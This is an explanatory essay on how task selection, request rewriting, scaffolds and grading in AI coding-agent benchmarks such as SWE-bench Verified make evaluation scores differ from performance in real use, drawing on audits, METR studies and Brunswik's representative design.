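# How prepared inputs in AI evaluations hide the conditions of real use

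## What happens to a task before the model sees it

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system an input and scores its output according to a rule. Developers run evaluations to see whether a new model beats the old one and whether it is safe to release, and buyers look at the published scores when they choose a product. Both groups assume that the score carries over to the work the system will do afterwards.

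Evaluators seldom give a system the kind of message a customer or colleague would send. They choose which tasks to include, clean up the wording, supply the relevant files, write software that helps the model act, and sometimes invent a person for it to talk to. *Input preparation* is everything evaluators do to change a task from the form it would have in use to the form the model receives in a test. The *deployment gap* is a system's score in an evaluation minus the score it would get on the same measure in actual use. Preparation is one cause of that gap. The gap can be negative, because some kinds of preparation make a system score lower than it would in use.

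### Model, agent, scaffold, harness

In these tests, a *model* is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. A *scaffold* is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, instructions and a loop. In the loop, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and gives the model the result, and the model writes the next command. The model and scaffold together make up an *agent*. The *harness* is the software the evaluator uses to feed in tasks, record what happens and compute the score.

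Usage in the field is less consistent than this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the company that makes the Claude models, treats "agent harness" as another name for the scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a vocabulary that changes faster than people can agree on it. Anthropic's guide also explains that a test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together. A model that scores 70% in one scaffold may therefore score differently in another.

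A *task* is a single test item with a defined input and a criterion for success. A *trial* is one attempt at a task. Evaluators usually run several trials because a model's output varies from run to run. A *grader* is the logic that scores each attempt. *Elicitation* is the effort to get the best performance a model can give, for instance by trying several sets of instructions or allowing more attempts.

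### A bug report on its way into a test

Suppose a developer types to a coding agent, "the csv export drops the last row again, can you fix it". The agent has access to the firm's whole codebase and any instruction files the team has accumulated over the years. It can ask the developer questions, though the developer may not answer right away. To turn this into a test, an evaluator has to change nearly everything about the situation.

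Evaluators first select the tasks. To test bug fixing, they need bugs with known fixes and a way to check the model's fix, so SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding problems, takes bug reports that developers of public software projects have already resolved. Sets built this way exclude bugs that nobody managed to fix.

Then somebody rewrites the request, because the developer's message doesn't specify which export is meant or what the file should contain, and a grader needs to know both. Anthropic advises evaluators to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to make everything the grader checks clear from the description. This makes the test fair, but few real requests are so complete. *RealSWE* (2026) found that 88% of real prompts to coding agents stated only the problem, with little or no context, compared with 7% of the tasks in two leading benchmarks.

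Some of this rewriting only restores what a human would have found out. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that public bug reports are collaborative, often involving long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, so the opening post was never a complete specification. An evaluator who fills in the details may be supplying exactly what the developer would have said if asked, but this still distorts the test because the agent no longer has to ask.

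The evaluator then chooses what material to give the agent. The agent may get the full codebase as it stood before the fix, get only the files that matter, or be told which function is faulty. Even the full codebase is tidier than what developers work with on the job. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), a post for software developers, lists what the usual coding benchmark leaves out: private libraries the model has never seen, the team's own conventions, instruction files that steer the agent, and a workspace where a dozen extensions share the limited room in the model's input.

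The agent also needs a scaffold, and the evaluator's may be better or worse than the developer's. A scaffold written for the test can break the job into steps that happen to suit the agent. It can also cut the job short, since most scaffolds and benchmarks stop an agent after a fixed time or number of steps, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). The paper cites cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) up to 50 million. An agent stopped well before that point will look weaker in the test than it would for a customer willing to pay for the extra tokens.

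Evaluators must also decide what to do about the developer who was going to answer questions after lunch. Having a person play this role is slow and expensive, so in many tests the agent has nobody to ask, and in others evaluators use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the customer, patient or colleague. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

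### Bad grading and leaked answers

A score can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to how the input was prepared. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example from WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. An agent asked how long a route would take answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the grader marked it correct even though the right answer was 63 minutes.

Preparing a task can also make correct solutions fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a bug report that asked for a Python tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests for the fix import a function called "get_annotation", which the report never mentions, so a good solution fails if it gives the function another name. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently,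 and found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) also cites work showing that project maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass the tests.

The model may also have seen the question in training, which is called contamination. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short snippet of one problem's description, the model returned the exact human-written fix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced verbatim details of another problem and its fix when given only the problem's identification number.

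Two fairly practical checks can separate the effect of preparation from bad grading, which happens after the model has answered, and contamination, which happens before the test begins. If careful people re-mark the same answers and the score changes, the grader was at fault. If the score drops on newly written tasks of the same kind and difficulty, the model had probably seen the old ones. Any difference from real use that remains after both checks comes from which tasks the evaluators chose and how they presented them to the model.

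OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark, classed about 30% of its tasks as broken. One common fault was a prompt that omits requirements the hidden tests enforce. Such a prompt looks a lot like a real request, but it is a bad test item because the grader accepts only one reading of it. The obvious repair is to write the missing requirement into the prompt. This is a form of input preparation, and it makes the test fairer but less like ordinary use. Contamination can hide the vagueness. OpenAI found that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass, because they had the information that the underspecified prompt left out.

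A benchmark can satisfy a checklist for rigor and still consist entirely of requests that no customer would write. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) sets two conditions: an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the skill in question, and the grader should record a success if and only if the agent has solved the task. One of the paper's examples is τ-bench, a customer-service test that includes some deliberately impossible requests. A program that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Such faults are worth fixing, but fixing them would not make the requests realistic. Some of the paper's advice even encourages less realistic tests, such as the recommendation to freeze the test environment and avoid websites that keep changing.

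### The gap as a formula

*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) defines an agent's trustworthiness in deployment as its expected score over the situations it would really meet, weighted by how often each occurs. Benchmarks estimate this score from a narrower set of situations. In this account, test and use differ only in their mix of situations. But the bug report above also reached the model differently in testing than in use, so a formula for the deployment gap also needs a term for how tasks reach the model.

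Write M(tasks, pipeline) for a system's expected score over some population of tasks when each task reaches the model through some pipeline. The pipeline takes in the wording, the material supplied, the scaffold and whoever answers questions. Then:

deployment gap = M(test tasks, test pipeline) − M(real tasks, real pipeline)

To split the gap, add and subtract a middle term, the score the system would get on real tasks if somebody prepared them all as the test does:

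selection part = M(test tasks, test pipeline) − M(real tasks, test pipeline)

preparation part = M(real tasks, test pipeline) − M(real tasks, real pipeline)

The two parts add up to the gap. The preparation part covers only what happens to a task once it is in the set, so it is narrower than input preparation as a whole, which includes the choice of tasks. Both parts assume a sound grader that applies one standard throughout, and test questions whose answers have not leaked. A leak would raise the score only on the test tasks, and the increase would be wrongly counted as selection. Microsoft's post draws much the same division without the algebra, arguing that benchmark tasks differ from a team's own tasks and that, even if they matched, the software around the model would still differ.

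An invented example shows how the split behaves. Say that 60% of the requests an agent gets in real use are clear and 40% are vague. Its success rates are these:

| | Clear requests | Vague requests | Real mixture (60/40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| As sent | 75% | 30% | 57% |

The evaluators keep only clear requests and prepare them, so they publish a score of 80%. In use, the agent succeeds on 75% of the clear requests, which make up 60% of the total, and on 30% of the rest. Its overall success rate is therefore 57%, which is 23 percentage points below the published score.

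How much of that 23-point drop comes from selection depends on which change we make first. If we start at the 80% in the table and put the vague requests back while still preparing every request, the score falls to 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68%, so selection accounts for 12 points. If we then stop preparing the requests, the score falls to 57%, so preparation accounts for 11. If we instead stop preparing first, with only clear requests in the set, the score falls from 80% to 75%, so preparation accounts for 5 points. Putting the vague requests back then lowers the score to 57%, so selection accounts for 18.

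Both calculations are correct. They disagree because preparation adds 20 points on vague requests and only 5 on clear ones, and the evaluators had removed the vague ones. Vague requests make up 40% of the total, so the extra 15 points on them add 6 points overall. Those 6 points count toward preparation if the vague requests are restored before preparation is undone, and toward selection if they are restored afterward. Averaging the two orders would attribute 15 points to selection and 8 to preparation. That is a reasonable convention for a report, but neither step has a true share.

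The order matters in practice because an experiment on tasks that have already survived selection measures the effect of preparation on those tasks only. Suppose a team roughens the wording of its existing benchmark and sees the score fall by 5 points. It might naturally conclude that wording hardly matters. In the invented case, the team would underestimate the effect by more than half, since preparation raises the score by 11 points on the requests that people actually send.

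### Where "ecological validity" comes from

Psychologists argued over a version of this problem decades before anyone tested a language model. Egon Brunswik noticed that his colleagues took great care in choosing which people to study but very little in choosing which situations to put them in. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) reviewed research on whether people can judge intelligence from appearance. One study had 274 judges but only 12 children for them to judge. Another author relied on a newspaper report of a crowd trying to tell a railway president from a criminal, which involved only two faces. Such work breaks a rule stated in Hammond's *Representative Design* (1998), that one may generalise only to the circumstances or objects one has sampled.

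Brunswik's remedy was *representative design*, which means sampling situations as well as people from the population the conclusion is about. *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik’s Representative Design* (Wolf, 2005) reprints a 1943 passage in which Brunswik asked for tests sampled from "the universe of the requirements a person happens to face". That would also work quite well as a specification for an AI benchmark.

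*The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes Brunswik's own demonstration. Over four weeks, an experimenter stopped a student at random moments in her day, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. Brunswik's book gives 174 such situations, of which he analysed 93, and her estimates correlated with the true sizes at about 0.99. He used only one student because he thought people are probably much more alike than situations are, and he wanted to know how far the finding held across situations. He admitted that the study took an almost inordinate amount of working time.

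Brunswik used *ecological validity* to mean something narrower, the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. The size of an image on the retina, for example, is a cue to the size of the object. Across the 93 situations, the correlation between the two was 0.70, but it fell to 0.14 when Brunswik left out objects smaller than ten centimetres. That the result depended so heavily on which situations were included seems a clear case for representative design.

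The term's meaning later changed. Hammond, writing in 1998, thought that someone had begun about 25 years earlier to use it for whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory, and he called the new use a corruption. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the change to the psychologist Martin Orne and considers both uses legitimate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also accepts the change, on the grounds that ideas evolve and a new meaning is not in itself a fault. AI researchers use the term in the newer, looser sense, sometimes while citing a source that used the older one. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) defines ecological validity as the extent to which benchmark tasks resemble real workflows, but for this definition it cites Brunswik's 1956 book, where the term means a correlation.

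Vagueness is a more serious complaint than the drift. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) objects that researchers dismiss experiments as lacking ecological validity without saying what they mean by it, and urges them to name the context they care about. If they do, the loose sense of the term is usable. Ecological validity is then the degree to which test conditions resemble the conditions the result is meant to apply to. Somebody can check whether a test is realistic for developers who send one-line requests about a private codebase, but "realistic" by itself is hard to confirm or dispute.

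### Best performance and ordinary performance

Hammond records two objections that experimental psychologists made to Brunswik. The first was that situations are difficult or impossible to sample. This objection is much weaker for AI systems, because developers' exchanges with coding agents leave records, and *RealSWE* drew its figures from a large collection of them. The second, which Hammond found much harder to answer, was that experimenters often don't want to generalise. They want to know what happens under the conditions that test their hypothesis, and are not concerned with everyday life.

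A test of an AI system can also measure either what the system can do at best or what it will do in ordinary use, and heavy preparation is a fault only in the second kind of test. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can fix the export bug at all should write the clearest possible report, build the best scaffold available and allow plenty of attempts. The 80% in the invented example is a step towards that answer, and more elicitation might raise it, but a firm about to hand the agent to its staff needs the 57% figure.

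Even with identical inputs, the two questions can require different measures. Anthropic's guide describes pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, the chance that it succeeds every time. An agent that succeeds on 75% of single attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. A programmer who can test each attempt and discard the failures may care about the 98%, while an airline whose customers each get one attempt will care about consistency. How far evaluators should push elicitation is still debated in tests for dangerous capabilities, where the user to worry about may be skilled and patient.

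Problems arise when people treat a measure of what a system can do as a forecast of how it will perform in ordinary use. Microsoft's post describes managers who order a whole team to switch to the model at the top of a leaderboard. The team's instruction files then stop working as they did, and nobody connects the trouble with the switch. The opposite mistake is to treat a score from a test with a tight limit on steps as the most that a system can do. An evaluation that combines tidy requests with a short time limit can lead to both mistakes, because its score may be too high as a forecast of ordinary use and too low as an estimate of what the system can do.

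## Which tasks are kept and which are thrown out

An evaluator can change a score substantially by choosing which tasks to keep, without altering any of them. SWE-bench, the set of coding problems mentioned earlier, is a good example because OpenAI has published how many tasks it threw out and why.

### From bug report to test

SWE-bench draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Users of these projects post *issues*, mostly bug reports, on the code-hosting site GitHub. To settle an issue, someone submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to the code. SWE-bench uses pull requests that settled an issue, changed the project's own tests, and were accepted ("merged") by the project. For each one, the model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was just before the change, and has to write a fix.

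The model's fix then counts only if it passes two sets of tests that the model isn't shown. The tests in the first set failed on the old code and passed once the human fix was in. Those in the second set passed both before and after the human fix, and are meant to catch a fix that breaks something else.

The procedure uses each issue as the user posted it, so nearly all the preparation of the task itself is selection, and that selection is already quite strong. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) argue that taking only merged changes that also modify the tests heavily favours small, isolated bugs. For example, a change that reworked half a codebase but added no tests can't become a task.

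The procedure also ties the grade to one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function accepted a "copy" option but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. An agent has to work out whether this is a bug, and could then reasonably make the option work, remove it, or warn people that it does nothing. The project's developers decided to phase the option out, so the hidden test passes only if the code issues a warning with the exact text they chose, including the version number in which the phasing-out began. They chose that text in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see, so OpenAI calls the task nearly impossible.

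### How 93 developers removed two thirds of the tasks

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could act on their own, but suspected that tasks like this one made the models look less capable than they were. In 2024 it had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. They rated from 0 to 3 how badly each issue was underspecified and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. Three developers rated each task separately and the most severe rating counted, so a single 2 or 3 was enough to remove it.

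The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% as having unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other serious faults. That left about 540, and OpenAI took 500, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could. It called the result SWE-bench Verified.

Letting the most severe rating decide is a strict rule, and OpenAI accepts that it probably discards too many issues. If the three developers judged independently and each objected to 15% of the issues, the rule would flag 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, which is close to the actual 38.3%. Real developers looking at the same vague issue will often agree, so the true rate for a single developer could be higher than 15%. The share of issues that a typical developer found too vague to test fairly must lie between 13%, if no two developers ever objected to the same issue, and 38.3%, if they always agreed.

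With the same scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33.2% of those in Verified. OpenAI took this as confirmation that the original benchmark had underestimated what agents could do.

### Impossible tasks and vague ones

To test whether it had simply thrown out the hard tasks, OpenAI sorted tasks by how long the developers thought each would take. If the filter had only replaced long tasks with short ones, scores within each time band would have stayed the same. That seems to be what happened with SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset that its makers had chosen to be easier. With Verified, scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two shortest, which hold most of the tasks. OpenAI concluded that it had removed impossible tasks from every band.

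This is a good answer to the objection that Verified only contains shorter tasks, although OpenAI concedes that a shift toward easier tasks may explain part of the rise. It is a much weaker answer to the objection that Verified leaves out vague tasks, because OpenAI had asked the developers to estimate how long a task would take *assuming nothing was wrong with it*. A two-line fix would therefore have gone into the shortest band even if it took half a day to find out what the user meant. Removing such tasks raises the band's score whether they were impossible or only needed some investigation.

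The published totals allow a rough check on the word "impossible". GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks that were kept, and these made up 31.7% of the total, so its successes on them amount to 10.5% of the original set. It solved 16% of the original set, so the other 5.5 points must have come from the discarded tasks, of which it passed about 8%. This estimate is loose because OpenAI ran each scaffold only once and introduced a new harness along with the new set. Still, it suggests that the discarded tasks were much harder to pass than the others, but that a 2024 model could pass some of them.

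OpenAI could hardly have kept the vague issues, because most of them also had tests that could reject a valid solution. Vague issues affected 38.3% of the tasks and such tests affected 61.1%, which adds up to 99.4%, but OpenAI removed only 68.3%. At least 31.1% of the tasks must therefore have had both faults, which is at least four in five of those with vague issues. This overlap makes sense, because when an issue leaves several fixes open, tests written for one of them will often fail the others. To keep the vague issues, OpenAI would have had to give up automatic grading or let the agent ask what the user wanted.

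That trade-off was reasonable for OpenAI, which wanted to find out what its models could do, but it makes Verified a poor predictor of how an agent will handle ordinary requests. *RealSWE* found that most of these come with little or no context. Brand and Denain call the benchmark "a somewhat biased subset of real-world coding" and note that the developers' screening also removed issues that an agent might have solved with more context.

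In an older example from medicine, a filter of this sort stayed in place after the product went into use. Google had developed a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, watched nurses use it in Thai clinics. Some nurses had to take the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough, and the system rejected images below a certain quality. This was a sensible precaution against wrong diagnoses, but a patient whose photograph was rejected might then have to travel to a specialist. An accuracy figure that covers only the gradable photographs leaves out that patient, just as a score on Verified leaves out the developer with a vague request.

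### Small fixes in well-known projects

The 500 surviving tasks cover a fairly narrow range of programming work. Bug fixes make up 87% of the set, and nearly half of all the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. By Brand and Denain's count, the 2024 screeners expected 39% of the tasks to take under 15 minutes, another 52% to take under an hour, and only three tasks to take more than four hours. These estimates may be too low. When engineers did four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four tasks are far too few to correct the other estimates.

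Benchmarks with the same label can contain different work if their builders choose tasks by different rules. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compares 2,487 tasks from five public benchmarks, three of which are meant to test whether agents can add features to software. FEA-Bench uses pull requests that add new functions or classes, and gives the agent their names. FeatBench uses only pull requests that change existing functions without adding or deleting any. The builders of FeatureBench create tasks without pull requests, by deleting at least 100 lines of working code and having the agent restore the missing behaviour.

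To compare the benchmarks, the researchers described each reference solution along three axes. *Spread* is how widely the change reaches across the project's files and directories. *Novelty* is the number of lines added divided by the total number added and deleted. *Centrality* covers how many other parts of the program are connected to the changed code, how often developers have changed it recently and how complex it is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two axes. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, although both consist mainly of bug fixes and were built in much the same way from different projects.

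These differences matter for scores, because across 14,922 runs with six agents, successes tended to come on changes with low spread and low centrality. Most of the reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified touch a single file, so an agent will probably do worse than its Verified score when a team asks it to change a component that half the product depends on. Shayanfar and colleagues suggest that teams profile their finished changes in the same way and choose test tasks that match. This resembles Brunswik's representative design, but the profile covers only the code that changed, so a team would still have to check separately whether the tasks are worded like its own requests.

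### OpenAI drops Verified, then Pro

By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were hard or broken. Its audit, described earlier, found serious faults in 82 of 138 tasks, so at least 16% of the full set was faulty even though every task had already passed three reviewers. Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% the year before, after examining 40 tasks that the five leading agents had all failed. OpenAI's figure is probably more reliable, because it examined more than three times as many tasks and had at least six engineers review each one.

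Many of the faults came from how issues were originally paired with pull requests. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct fix didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned. In one example from OpenAI, a pull request had fixed three separate issues with a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, but the task description came from only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. This can happen whenever a developer does several jobs at once, as developers often do.

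OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, citing these faults and the leaked answers, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited Pro as well. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public set), and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

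The top score of 80.3% is a little odd. By the agents' count, about 23% of the tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. That figure leaves out the broken tasks whose tests were too lax, since those would only help a model. A model that failed the whole 23% could score no more than 77%, so the best model must have passed some of these tasks, perhaps by guessing the missing requirement or remembering it from training. Tasks labelled broken in these audits are evidently not always impossible, which is another reason to doubt that all the tasks OpenAI threw out in 2024 were impossible.

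OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks from scratch. That should end mismatches between issues and pull requests, but it would also mean that whoever writes the request can know what the tests will check, which no ordinary user can know.

### Fixes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Even a well-chosen task with fair tests can give a misleading score if passing the tests is easier than meeting the standard people apply at work. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined this in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models without being told who or what had written them. Most of the fixes had passed the tests.

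Maintainers are also somewhat inconsistent. When METR gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore scaled its results so that a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and they would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem.

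This result concerns grading, since the tasks and their wording stayed the same while the standard for success changed. The formula for the deployment gap assumes one standard throughout, so these 24 points shouldn't be added to the effects of selection and preparation. But part of the difference does come from what the agents had to work with, because they got one attempt and no comments, while a human contributor would usually hear what was wrong and try again. METR says it isn't claiming a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and thinks better instructions could resolve many of the rejections. That seems right for the complaints about style, which one round of comments might clear up, but it is less obvious for the fixes that didn't work.

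METR's calculation also assumes that maintainers would reject any fix that fails the tests. METR checked this on a small batch of failed fixes covering 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one of the issues. OpenAI's audit a few weeks earlier found many more unfair tests, but the audit covered tasks that a strong model kept failing. If the tests wrongly failed more good fixes than METR allowed for, the real difference is smaller than 24 points. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current agents may well write code that maintainers like better.

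### Time horizons on untidy tasks

METR is better known for its *time horizon* measure. Kwa and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. When METR applied this measure to its maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

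A horizon depends heavily on which tasks go into it. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software tasks, partly because the models processed images poorly. When it updated its own set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks and that the update had slightly changed what it was estimating.

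METR's researchers had worried from the start that their tasks were too tidy. They listed 16 features that make a task "messy", such as irreversible mistakes, resources that run out, and no easy way to tell whether one has succeeded. Messiness lowered the performance of AI systems more than that of people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points to the comparison between the messier and tidier halves of the tasks that take a person at least a minute. No model's success rate passed 30% on the messier half. The article argues that this should have been the headline result, since METR's own researchers had said that messiness captures some of the difference between their tasks and real work.

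METR's case rests more on the trend than on the level. It repeated the analysis on subsets of tasks filtered by length or messiness, and reported that its results did not seem especially sensitive to which tasks it included. That is compatible with the criticism that the level is too high for real work. Suppose the horizon on tidy tasks doubles every *d* months and the horizon on messy tasks is always *k* times shorter. Both then grow at the same rate, and the messy horizon reaches any given length *d* × log₂(*k*) months after the tidy one. If *d* is four and *k* is eight, the tidy figure is eight times too high for real work, but the horizon on real work reaches that figure a year later.

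Much therefore depends on whether *k* stays constant. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially while models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. One of the judgment tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from a single date, so they can't show whether the difference is growing.

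One reason for the contrast may be that developers train models on much the same kind of task that evaluators prefer. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for its successes, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Automatic grading also needs checkable answers, so a benchmark that keeps only such tasks samples from the area where training has helped most. If this explains the contrast, *k* could grow as training continues, because models would keep improving faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

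Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between extrapolated horizons and real work is growing. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task their models can handle in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If these ratios stayed constant and both horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag the extrapolation by 20 or 21 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026, which would mean the lag is lengthening, though four months is a short period for judging a trend. The extrapolated horizons are also estimates based on the models' scores on a general index of capabilities, so some of the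 33-fold difference may come from errors in those estimates rather than from the untidiness of real work.

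## Rewriting the request

After choosing a task, evaluators must decide how to word the request. Researchers have tested how much the wording matters by making benchmark requests worse in ways that imitate real users. In these experiments, splitting a request over several messages has lowered models' performance the most. Leaving out what the user wants to happen has also lowered it considerably, while casual wording has made little difference to coding agents.

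### What developers leave out

*RealSWE*, the source of the earlier comparison between real prompts and benchmark tasks, sorts the content of a request into categories based on GitHub's standard forms. A bug report can contain the problem (with any error message), the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, environment details such as software versions, and additional information such as links and dates. A feature request can contain the feature, the motivation for it, and additional information.

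The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label 718 real prompts and 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro in this way. The real prompts came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. About 64% of them stated only the problem or the requested feature, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark problems. The 88% and 7% given earlier also include requests whose only other content was "additional information".

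Real prompts are longer than this suggests, probably because developers paste in error messages, which count as part of the problem. The prompts average 1,427 characters, compared with averages of 1,672 to 2,776 for four coding benchmarks.

The 718 prompts also leave out much of what coding agents receive. The researchers started with 1,589 opening messages and discarded more than half, mostly because a model or a software tool had written the text. In 523 cases the message was a plan that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had produced. Such a plan probably gives an agent much more to go on than a typed request does. The 88% therefore describes how developers write, and may understate how much information agents get.

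### Several versions of the same task

To measure how much the missing information matters, the researchers made several versions of each task while keeping the code, the reference solution and the hidden tests the same. GPT-5.4 first sorted the lines of the original request into the categories, leaving their wording unchanged. It then rewrote the lines in each category as casual, confident instructions, the most common style among real prompts, but kept code, error messages and file paths as they were. The researchers could then build a request from any combination of categories.

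This only works if the original contains every category, and just 302 of the 1,229 problems did. Another 101 bug reports lacked only environment details, which the researchers filled in from the software package each task runs in. They dropped 22 tasks because of sorting errors, leaving 381 tasks (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests).

One of the bug fixes concerns Sphinx, a program that builds documentation. The original report is williamdes (2020), *glossary duplicate term with a different case*. These are its main parts next to the version an agent gets in the realistic test:

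| | Original report | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A warning that stops the build: "duplicate term description of mysql, other instance in glossary" | "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing," followed by the same warning |
| Steps to reproduce | Commands to download the phpMyAdmin project, install Sphinx and build the documentation | None |
| Desired behaviour | "MySQL != mysql term right ?" | None |

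In code, "!=" means "is not equal to", so the user wants Sphinx to accept MySQL and mysql as two separate terms. An agent that sees only the short version could reasonably merge the two entries or hide the warning instead. The original is also informal, but it includes the one fact needed to choose between these fixes.

### What the missing details cost

The researchers ran seven models on the original requests and on a realistic mix. About three quarters of the requests in the mix contained only the problem or the feature, and the rest contained that and additional information. Every model solved fewer tasks with the realistic requests. Success rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.0 for MiniMax M3 (34.1% to 30.1%) to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro (53.9% to 45.9%). Success fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and by 3.7 on feature requests.

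The ranking changed only in the middle. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. On realistic requests it leads Qwen by half a point, which is effectively a tie, but this matters to a buyer because MiMo costs 6.5 cents per task and Qwen costs 16.1.

Agents did little extra work to make up for the missing information. Six of the seven models took more steps, but only 1.8% more on average, or about one extra step in a run of 50. Their costs rose by 6.2%. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, took slightly fewer steps and cost slightly less. The researchers interpret the increase as extra exploration that wasn't enough to close the gap. An increase this small could equally mean that the agents mostly didn't detect that anything was missing.

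To see which details mattered, the researchers removed categories one at a time and reran four of the models. The table gives the share of requests that contain each category and the average change in success rate, in percentage points, when it was removed.

| Category | Real prompts | Benchmark problems | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% | −8.0 |
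| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% | −0.8 |
| Bug fixes: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% | +0.7 |
| Bug fixes: additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% | −1.8 |
| Feature requests: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% | −3.4 |
| Feature requests: additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% | +0.7 |

Removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered all four models' scores by between 7.1 and 8.9 points. The result for motivation is less certain, because DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 points without it and the other three lost 3 or less. Removing the other categories didn't consistently lower scores. A developer who wants a bug fixed would therefore gain more from writing one sentence about the correct behaviour than from a full report.

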